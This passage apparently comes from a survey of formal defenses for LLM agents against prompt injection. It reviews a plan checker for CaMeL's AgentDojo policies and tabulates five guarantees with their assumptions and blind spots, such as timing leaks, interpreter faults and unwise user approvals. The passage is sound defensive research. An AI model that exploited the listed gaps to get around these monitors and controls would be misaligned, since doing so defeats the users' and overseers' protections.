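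The checker fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Some of the others depend on facts that are unknown until the agent runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those. The method also considers impossible paths through loops, so it blocks some safe plans. Because it checks the plan and not the interpreter, it wouldn't find the faults that Garby and colleagues discovered in CaMeL's label tracking.

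### The guarantees side by side

| Result | What it protects | Main assumptions | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference for the LLMbda calculus (Garby and colleagues) | Trusted results from untrusted inputs, and secrets from outside observers | Correct source labels, checks on sensitive tools, and data sources inside the program | Leaks through whether a program finishes, and bad endorsements |
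| Fence theorem (Dongol) | User data, against leaks that only an injection makes possible | A monitor on every request, injections of one call each, a fixed schedule of obedience and hidden refusals | Harmful actions without a leak, multi-agent systems and timing |
| Origin fixed at write time (Louck) | Important actions, against untrusted memory | Correctly identified channels and independent confirming sources | Misleading answers and memory shared between agents |
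| Approval at a gate (Jiang and colleagues) | Values sent to sensitive tools, and the planner's behaviour | Correct source labels, accurate displays and, for tool values, approvals the user intends | Unwise approvals, timing and whether the agent finishes |
| Plan checking (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Rules about the order and arguments of planned tool calls | A faithful translation of the plan and correct source labels | Facts known only when the agent runs, and faults in the interpreter |
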